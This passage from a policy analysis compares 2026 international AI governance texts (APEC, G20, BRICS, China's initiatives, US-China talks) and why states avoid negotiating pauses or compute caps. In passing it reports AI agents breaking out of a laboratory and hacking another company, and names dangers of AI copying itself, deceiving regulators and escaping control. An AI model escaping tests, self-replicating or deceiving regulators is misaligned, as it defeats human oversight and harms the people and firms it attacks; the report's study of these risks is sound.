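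Trump's administration also makes rules that affect other countries. Three days before the speech, it restricted remote access to advanced chips. Business Standard reports that the restriction affects data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which need American licences. The first four belong to APEC, so their leaders had reason to question how the restriction fits with Trump's opposition to regulation from abroad.

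### What China obtained as APEC host

As APEC host in 2026, China held a forum on AI in Chengdu in July, ahead of the leaders' meeting. The forum called for AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) says observers expected AI regulation to be one of the two subjects China would push hardest. But the leaders' text contains no common rules on AI and only commends APEC's efforts to "advance discussions".

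Unlike the Carolina Principles, the APEC leaders' *Shenzhen Outlook* (2026) names some dangers. It encourages governments to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies". A cyberattack that uses AI would presumably count as deliberate misuse, but an agent that escapes from a test would not, because nobody intended it to escape.

The passages on innovation refer to "digital and emerging technologies" and use the term "AI" only in the name of an earlier document. Negotiators had still not agreed on the text two evenings before the leaders adopted it. According to UDN, Taiwan's delegation said the negotiators were arguing about terms such as "AI" and "SI", but warned against seeing this simply as a fight between Washington and Beijing.

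The earlier document is APEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026–2030)* (2025), which leaders adopted in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025. It opens with AI's potential to reshape economies and raise productivity. In Shenzhen, the leaders also issued a statement on employment, which Xinhua published in Chinese. The statement promises retraining, better digital skills and stronger protection of workers' rights. It describes technology as a source of jobs and does not mention that AI might eliminate any.

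China got less from its year as host than the United States did because both forums work by consensus, which favours a host that asks less of other governments. Under the Carolina Principles, governments should be careful about adding rules, but a government that wants strict rules can sign them and still write those rules at home. Common international rules would require some governments to change what they do, which gives them a reason to object.

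China also may not have pushed very hard. APEC leaders failed to agree on a joint text in 2018, and Beijing would not have wanted to repeat that at its own summit with Trump present. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that China chose to call the text an "outlook" rather than a declaration.

### China's list of dangers

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023 shortly before the Bletchley summit, covers both control of AI and access to it. It calls on developers to keep AI under human control and on governments to prevent terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing it. The United States had tightened its chip controls that week, and the initiative also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

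The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points concern development. China wants countries to share computing power, data and open-source models, to help developing countries with infrastructure and training, and to agree on technical standards, including for AI's energy use. One point covers safety and proposes risk assessments, systems for testing AI, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. The plan does not specify which dangerous abilities developers should test for, although ministers in Seoul had done so a year earlier.

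#### Why unequal access counts as a risk

Most Western lists of AI risks cover harm that AI systems cause, but Beijing also counts harm to countries that lack AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The phrase probably refers to the industrial revolution, which made a few countries rich and powerful enough to dominate others, including China. If AI is as important as its developers say, a country that goes without it for 20 years could fall behind in the same way.

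For China, US controls on chip exports belong on that list because they create some of the inequality. Washington sees them as a safety measure, because a model that can find thousands of software flaws is dangerous in an opponent's hands and harder to build without advanced chips. Wording about "shared risks" cannot resolve the two governments' disagreement over whether the controls are a risk or a protection against one.

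Another argument against the controls, which Chinese officials rarely make, is that they could lead to less safety testing. A laboratory short of chips has to divide them between training its next model and testing its current one, and it may cut the testing if it is trying to catch up. But a laboratory with fewer chips will probably have a weaker model to test. Which effect is larger depends on how much the shortage slows Chinese developers, whose open models have stayed close enough to the American ones to worry American officials.

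Xi emphasises different concerns to different audiences. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), citing the Chinese account, reports that he returned to his theme of human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen. In Shanghai he had talked about open-source AI and help for developing countries. The September agreement to hold a regular dialogue with Washington does not seem to have changed this approach. Beijing can use the dialogue to discuss dangerous systems with the only other country that builds the strongest ones, and can complain about access in other forums.

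### BRICS

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It has also admitted other countries, including Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of this governance, respect for each country's laws and more attention to the needs of developing countries. They also wanted safeguards against AI developers using data without authorisation, and fair payment for people whose work is in that data.

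The Rio statement reflects more than China's agenda. Brazil chaired the summit, and Xi did not attend. The concern about payment for data suits countries whose newspapers, music and public records help train models that foreign companies sell back to them, but Chinese developers need such data as much as American ones do.

Xi was more specific at the next summit, in New Delhi in 2026. He proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI and a shared cloud platform, which The Daily Jagran describes as an alternative to expensive Western systems. A ministry in Ethiopia, for example, could then run a free model on shared computers instead of using an American subscription that Washington might cut off. But the ministry would still depend on someone else's computers, and if most of them were Chinese, Beijing would have the kind of influence over Ethiopia that allies discovered Washington had over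 them in June.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, on the day it published its Action Plan. Xi first promoted it himself at the APEC summit in Gyeongju in November 2025; Trump had left before the leaders met. Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»* (2025) reports that Xi said the organisation could set rules for governing AI, increase cooperation and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials named Shanghai as a possible headquarters. China has since launched the organisation.

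The 28 countries that formed AI partnerships with China in Shanghai in July 2026 are the most likely supporters, although a partnership does not make them members. Small states are probably drawn by practical benefits, such as training for officials, cheap computing power or help adapting a model to their language.

"Setting rules" could mean that a body of this kind publishes voluntary technical standards, or that its founding agreement obliges members to apply what a majority adopts. Even binding rules would cover only members, so they could affect a developer in California only indirectly. For example, if 40 members agreed to buy AI for their hospitals only from companies with a common safety certificate, an American company that wanted their business would have to obtain it. This would give real influence to the organisation and to whichever government had the most say over the certificate.

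The project is in tension with China's position that the United Nations should lead. China can reply that a specialised body supports the UN's work, as many regional organisations do, and that the UN's panel and yearly meeting, which have almost no money, cannot build data centres. A sceptic would point out that China has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, whereas it designed this organisation and offered to host it. Both points are correct. China's case would be stronger if the organisation submitted its standards to UN bodies instead of asking members to adopt them directly.

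### The texts side by side

The table compares the American-hosted, Chinese-hosted and BRICS texts.

| Text | Dangers it names | What it proposes on access | Who should make rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | None specifically | Voluntary partnerships and help with skills | Each country, mostly through existing laws |
| G20 innovation statement, 2026 | Weaknesses in supply chains | Wider access to "secure and trustworthy" models | Each country |
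| APEC *Shenzhen Outlook*, 2026 | Data breaches, scams, deliberate misuse | Narrower digital divides | No common rules; voluntary exchange of good practice |
| China's Action Plan, 2025 | Safety risks in general; AI's use of energy | Shared computing power, open-source models and training | States together, with a large role for the UN |
| BRICS statement, 2025 | Unequal access; unauthorised use of data | More technology for developing countries | The UN, with respect for national laws |

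The American-hosted texts contain less on safety than the G20 had already accepted. The G20 AI Principles of 2019, which both Washington and Beijing endorsed, call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. The G20's AI Prosperity Objectives (2026), a companion text from Chapel Hill about skills, acknowledge these principles but do not develop them.

### Principle or national advantage

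The principled argument for the American position is that governments regulate badly when they have to guess. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made this argument in Chapel Hill, urging governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. National governments also answer to their own voters, unlike an international regulator, and a universal treaty could be out of date before enough states ratified it.

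Huang's rule works well for small, frequent harms. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, a regulator can study the complaints and correct the problem. The rule works badly for an attack that stops a country's payments or spreads a disease, because the first actual case may be catastrophic. As recently as June 2026, an agent breaking out of a laboratory and hacking another company would have sounded hypothetical.

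The less generous reading is that the United States, as the leading country, gains most when there are no common rules, and has presented that interest as a principle. A government that holds a principle should follow it even when that is inconvenient. Washington asks others to worry about delayed adoption, but in June it cut the whole world off from two models, and in November it imposed licences on data centres in five other countries. It may have had good security reasons each time, but it evidently objects to rules that other governments write rather than to international restrictions on AI as such.

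Beijing's case for access is stronger than its critics acknowledge, because developing countries made the same case in Geneva without China's prompting. Chinese companies also give up real income by giving away models that cost a great deal to train. In return they gain users and influence, and an international system built on open-source AI would favour them over their American competitors, who mostly sell closed services.

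China's opposition to technology blockades is less consistent, because it has kept the option of cutting off other countries. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths during its trade dispute with the United States. Chinese officials defended this as a matter of national security, the same reason American officials give for restricting chip exports.

### Countries that sign both sets of texts

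India joined the consensus on the Carolina Principles, as The Tribune's *G20 Ministerial* reports, and had supported the BRICS statement a year earlier. Brazil and Indonesia also belong to both the G20 and BRICS, and none of the three had to contradict itself. Indonesia, for example, could apply its existing medical rules to a diagnostic tool, as the Carolina Principles recommend, while asking the United Nations for common standards, as BRICS does. Both sets of texts respect national sovereignty, and neither is binding.

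These governments have also not had to choose a supplier. They want American chips and investment as well as free Chinese models, and signing both texts keeps Washington and Beijing willing to offer them something. This motive is an inference from their interests, but India's record fits it well. India hosted the BRICS summit at which Xi proposed the shared cloud platform. Later, on 15 November, it was one of nine partners that signed a declaration with the United States in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Hindustan Times.

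Those two projects would be harder to combine than two sets of principles. If an Indian company filled a data centre with advanced American chips and connected it to a BRICS cloud, Chinese developers might be able to use the chips remotely. The American rule of 16 November was meant to prevent this kind of remote use in five other countries, so India would probably have to keep the data centre off the BRICS cloud or use different chips.

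## Why states raise some risks and avoid others

Between 2023 and 2026 governments talked readily about hackers, terrorists and accidents, but almost never negotiated over how fast companies should build frontier AI. Four explanations are plausible, though none fits every case. States may prefer to raise risks that threaten all of them and are easy to discuss. They may react to the latest incident, or discuss whatever worries the ministry in charge. Or each may be protecting its competitive position in AI.

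### Shared harm at little cost

If states choose risks that threaten all of them and that they can discuss without revealing much, they are likely to raise criminal attacks early and state espionage later or not at all. The G7's exercises on attacks against banks fit this prediction, as does the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which did not require either president to change anything.

Governments do not consistently raise the risk of biological weapons, even though an engineered pandemic would endanger every country and a government reveals nothing by naming the danger. Ministers named it in Seoul, but the Paris and New Delhi declarations and the US-China texts of September 2026 do not mention it.

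One reason may be that officials in Washington and Beijing have had different problems in mind. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. In American documents, the concern was how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A chatbot that refuses to discuss poisons might satisfy the Chinese test, but an American tester would still want to know what the model could do if someone got past the refusal.

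Agreements on topics where states give up little are also weak evidence of commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, calls private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk" because a state gives up nothing by making them.

Even general talks can reveal sensitive information. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks would let Washington see China's progress and failures in AI, and weaknesses the US might exploit (reported in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read such remarks too, which gives them a reason to keep the talks vague.

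### The latest incident

If incidents drive agendas, governments should raise a risk soon after an event makes it vivid. World leaders' yearly speeches at the United Nations offer a rough test. AI came up twice in 2017 and in about 39 speeches in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, compared with five delegations' statements in 2022.

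Incidents can't explain the whole increase. Many speakers in 2026 were concerned about fair access to AI, an issue to which no break-in had drawn more attention. AI had also become a much larger part of the world economy.

The Security Council is a clearer example. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The G7 finance ministers' quick response to Mythos is another example.

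Incidents alone do not explain whether governments raise AI risks. G20 ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in without naming any danger from AI. At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophic harm before any comparable incident had happened.

Incidents explain the timing of talks better than their content. Governments that already want action can use an incident to press for it, while others keep their position despite the same news. At the Security Council meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

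### The ministry in charge

Two G20 ministerial meetings in 2026 make an unusually good comparison because they took place within about a week of each other, both in North Carolina and both chaired by the United States. At the finance meeting in late August, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed an agenda that included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the Center for American Progress. The chair of the Financial Stability Board also raised frontier AI with the finance ministers. Innovation ministers then met in Chapel Hill and produced the Carolina Principles. The governments were largely the same, so the subjects probably differed in large part because different ministries attended.

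Bessent's work shows how a ministry's concerns can spread from one forum to another. In Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he says that he manages the relationship with China on AI and that his department began asking large banks about AI risks in March. An official who has spent months on banks' defences will probably think of cyberattacks first when preparing for talks with China.

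The US-China dialogue fits less well. Trade negotiators lead it, yet they left out chips, the biggest trade dispute about AI. Governments also choose which ministry to send, so Beijing's choice of a trade negotiator may partly reflect what it already wanted to talk about.

Sometimes a government has no better ministry to send to the talks. Asia Society argues that neither government has a single institution that can test models, has authority over national security, understands industrial policy and can coordinate diplomacy.

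### Leaders, followers and everyone else

The fourth explanation is that the leading country rejects limits on itself, while the other rejects limits that would keep it behind. In May, Bessent said the United States and China could talk about AI "because we are in the lead", according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026).

China's behaviour fits as well. Kimmel notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls from "behind", and expects it to treat AI the same way. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

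Countries much further behind also put growth first. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of African national AI strategies, finds that they all present AI as a way to transform the economy and take part in the digital world. Nigeria, for instance, ties AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy. The strategies cover safety unevenly and focus mostly on near-term risks.

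The United States rejects a freeze, although a leader ought to welcome one because it would preserve its lead. It may expect to pull further ahead, or it may expect China to cheat. But an explanation that can account for a leader either supporting or opposing a freeze does not predict much.

The explanation also leaves out countries that are barely competing to build frontier AI. On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier AI. Singapore, the EU and others joined, but the United States and China did not. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release and for governments to explore an international institution that would bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Most of these countries have no frontier developer, so the limits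 would mainly affect companies based elsewhere.

Despite these problems, rivalry best explains why limits on development are missing from the talks. The United States and China have avoided them both before and after the summer's incidents, regardless of which ministry they sent.

### Where rivals could safely cooperate

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to work out which kinds of research rival states could share without hurting themselves. They considered four dangers. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do damage. They then assessed four areas of research against these dangers.

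| Area | Example | Main dangers | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a rival hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Lower |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States bend a standard to suit their own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the computers for something else or tampers with them | Higher |
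| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking skill | Test methods help the rival bring out the same skill; tests reveal sensitive information | Higher |

Protocols are relatively safe because they usually write down what everyone already knows. Verification is safer if the inspector only confirms a claim the other side already made. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area.

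These criteria help to explain why an incident channel was easy for Washington and Beijing to agree on. Exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent hopes to do, is harder. American officials could share a protocol by explaining who tests a model, at what stage and what happens if it fails. But if they also shared the instructions that got a model to break into a practice network, Chinese developers could use them to make their own models better at hacking.

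Two governments might start with the risks they already describe in the same way. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for such risks by coding 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. They found strong agreement on only two: unreliable systems, and systems whose workings users cannot see. They rated agreement on dangerous capabilities as moderate and on privacy as weak.

Neither of the two strongest areas of agreement is a named subject in the official US-China texts. An unreliable chatbot in one country does little harm in the other, so each government can deal with its own. This supports the idea that rivals will negotiate over a risk only if it crosses borders. The study is now dated, though, because many of the American passages came from an executive order that has since been rescinded. It also deliberately left out international declarations to see what each country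 tells its own people.

Newer research does not settle the question. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 13 texts conceive of successful AI. Eight came from the EU, and the rest from the OECD, the G20, the UN and other bodies. No study yet appears to have systematically coded summit declarations for the risks they include and omit, so the four explanations rest on comparing a handful of cases.

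### A poll of former negotiators

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for a US-China dialogue. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six people who worked on AI safety and Track 2 talks. The ratings, from 1 to 5, covered the chance that governments would make meaningful progress on a topic and its importance in reducing serious risks.

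Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave it a better than even chance on only two topics: nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, four topics did best:

- models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives;
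- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Thirteen participants are too few for small differences in average ratings to be meaningful. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than 0.4 points. Kimmel also found the participants through personal connections and referrals, and all the former officials were American, so their ratings may be weak evidence of what the Chinese government considers feasible.

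The gap between the groups is still believable. The former officials had seen disputes over Taiwan and a balloon disrupt contacts that had nothing to do with either. Track 2 participants mostly meet in settings where nobody can commit a government, and they may underestimate how much harder it is to get governments to commit.

Repairing open-source software looks less promising on Bucknall and colleagues' criteria. As with incident alerts, a warning about an unrepaired flaw could help the recipient's hackers. Both governments could avoid this risk by reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers, but then they would hardly need a dialogue.

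### What Track 2 talks have contributed

Unofficial (Track 2) talks can supply official ones with topics and wording, but their influence is hard to trace. Tech Policy Press credits unofficial dialogues with helping to prepare the 2024 Geneva meeting, and mentions a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. In May 2026, Bessent said the new dialogue should keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The order of events suggests some influence, but he also had good reason to worry about criminals because of Mythos.

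Scientists at a Track 2 meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed "red lines" that included AI copying itself and deceiving regulators. Two months later, ministers in Seoul described much the same abilities as severe dangers. The meeting may have influenced the ministers, but some of the same scientists also advised governments, so the idea could have reached them that way instead. China did not sign the Seoul text, even though the idea may have come from the Beijing meeting.

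Officials seem to adopt the ideas that require less of them. Non-state actors became part of the American agenda, but verification, which Western and Chinese academics also recommended at a Track 2 meeting, does not appear in the US-China texts. Organisers may add to this tendency by favouring subjects that are safe to discuss. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns them that Track 2 meetings could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally reveal what a country can do.

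Track 2 talks can also cover subjects that officials leave out. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials and experts met in Beijing for four days to discuss the digital economy. They discussed semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), and still produced a joint text. Eleven months later, Bessent and He Lifeng left chip controls out of their AI talks in New York.

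### Subjects that governments seldom negotiate

#### Pausing or slowing development

Calls for a slowdown have come mostly from outside government. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British politician Philip Hunt urged ministers gathering in New Delhi in February 2026 to take up a pause on superintelligence. The ministers' declaration did not mention a pause. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments and developers create a way to slow or pause frontier AI together. Earlier that year, the company had weakened its own promise to halt dangerous work and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

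By September the idea had reached the United Nations, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", Aguirre reports. But the leaders who joined the Norwegian and Finnish call that week did not go so far as to suggest an outright slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late for a pause, but he was open to a UN convention on safeguards, The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Foreign Minister warns it’s too late to pause AI development* reports.

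Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September, before his first AI session with China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also made his answer depend on others, saying in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined.

Whether a pause is possible depends partly on what each side prefers. If the United States and China would both rather stop together than race, each needs only good evidence that the other has stopped. If each would rather continue secretly while the other pauses, an agreement also needs penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. Anthropic fears the second situation and warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

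Another objection to Anthropic's proposal, raised by industry rivals and White House officials, is that the company exaggerates the worst cases to slow its competitors (Channels TV, *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, 2026). A joint pause would slow Anthropic too, but it would also protect any lead the company had at the time.

#### Limits on computing power

Governments could instead cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model. The EU already uses a computing threshold to decide which developers have extra safety duties, but developers may still exceed it.

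A cap on the computing power used to train AI models would weaken as training methods improved. Suppose governments allowed no training run above 10^26 operations, and developers learned each year to get the same result with a third of the computing power. After two years, a run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the cap was set. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It recommends that governments track AI chips now and that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are, without yet agreeing to stop anything.

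Governments would find it difficult to disclose where their data centres are, because an enemy could use the list to choose targets for missiles or hackers. Limits on computing power would also bring the dispute over chips into the talks, since China would surely ask why it should accept a cap while the United States restricts its chip supply.

#### Automated AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to build better AI. The concern is that a model might eventually improve itself with little human help, with each improved version speeding up the development of the next. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Aguirre writes that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to halt work on self-improving AI.

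China's guidance for its own developers also lists self-improving models as a danger, so the worry extends beyond the West. The September texts do not mention this danger. One practical problem is defining what to limit. A company might have 10,000 AI agents writing code, some fixing customers' software and others improving the program that trains its next model. An inspector would struggle to tell the two kinds of work apart, and the company could move agents from one to the other within minutes.

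#### Concentration of power

AI could also give one company, one government or a small group of people more power than anyone else could check. Governments discuss only parts of this problem. The Paris statement covers market concentration, and China complains about American control of technology. Bessent told Congress that large laboratories must not control their own regulators ("regulatory capture") and argued for open models.

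All of these complaints are about somebody else's power. A government could also use AI to monitor its opponents, or to run an army with few soldiers who might refuse orders, but no government has an obvious reason to propose limits on itself. Governments' silence about these uses fits the fourth explanation, although it would probably continue even if nobody were racing.

### The argument over starting small

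MacCarthy and Schonander want the United States and China to begin with a short list of technical risks and leave out chip controls and access to American models. They also warn against using the talks to make China restrict its open models. Under their plan, the two sides would not bargain, and each would adopt whatever it found useful in the other's methods. They are responding to people such as Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American AI.

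The best argument for their plan is the record of US-China talks. A demand for limits in the first session could confirm Beijing's suspicion of a trap and end the dialogue before the officials knew each other. Small agreements can also make later ones easier. Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal". In November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com, Bessent said the two countries would need to deal with new areas of risk as the technology advanced.

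Critics reply that the gravest risks may arrive before talks address them. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a ban, arguing that testing models before release and controlling exports do far too little about AI that could overpower governments. The Center for American Progress does not call for a treaty yet, but it wanted the United States to ask China directly in September about slowing development. It thinks Beijing might listen because chaos from a runaway American model could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Critics can also point out that narrow talks suit governments that want to do nothing. Kimmel acknowledges that both sides may want to look responsible while delaying anything binding.

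Starting with narrow topics is clearly sensible if automated research is ten years from a dangerous level. But if that level is two years away and negotiators spend those years comparing test procedures, they will be too late to set limits. Experts disagree about the timing, so negotiators would do well to choose narrow topics that would also be useful if they later needed broad limits.

Research on verification is the best candidate. Bucknall and colleagues rate it among the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. It would also address Anthropic's worry about hidden training runs, and neither country would have to slow down to begin. Neither government has publicly put it on the dialogue's agenda.
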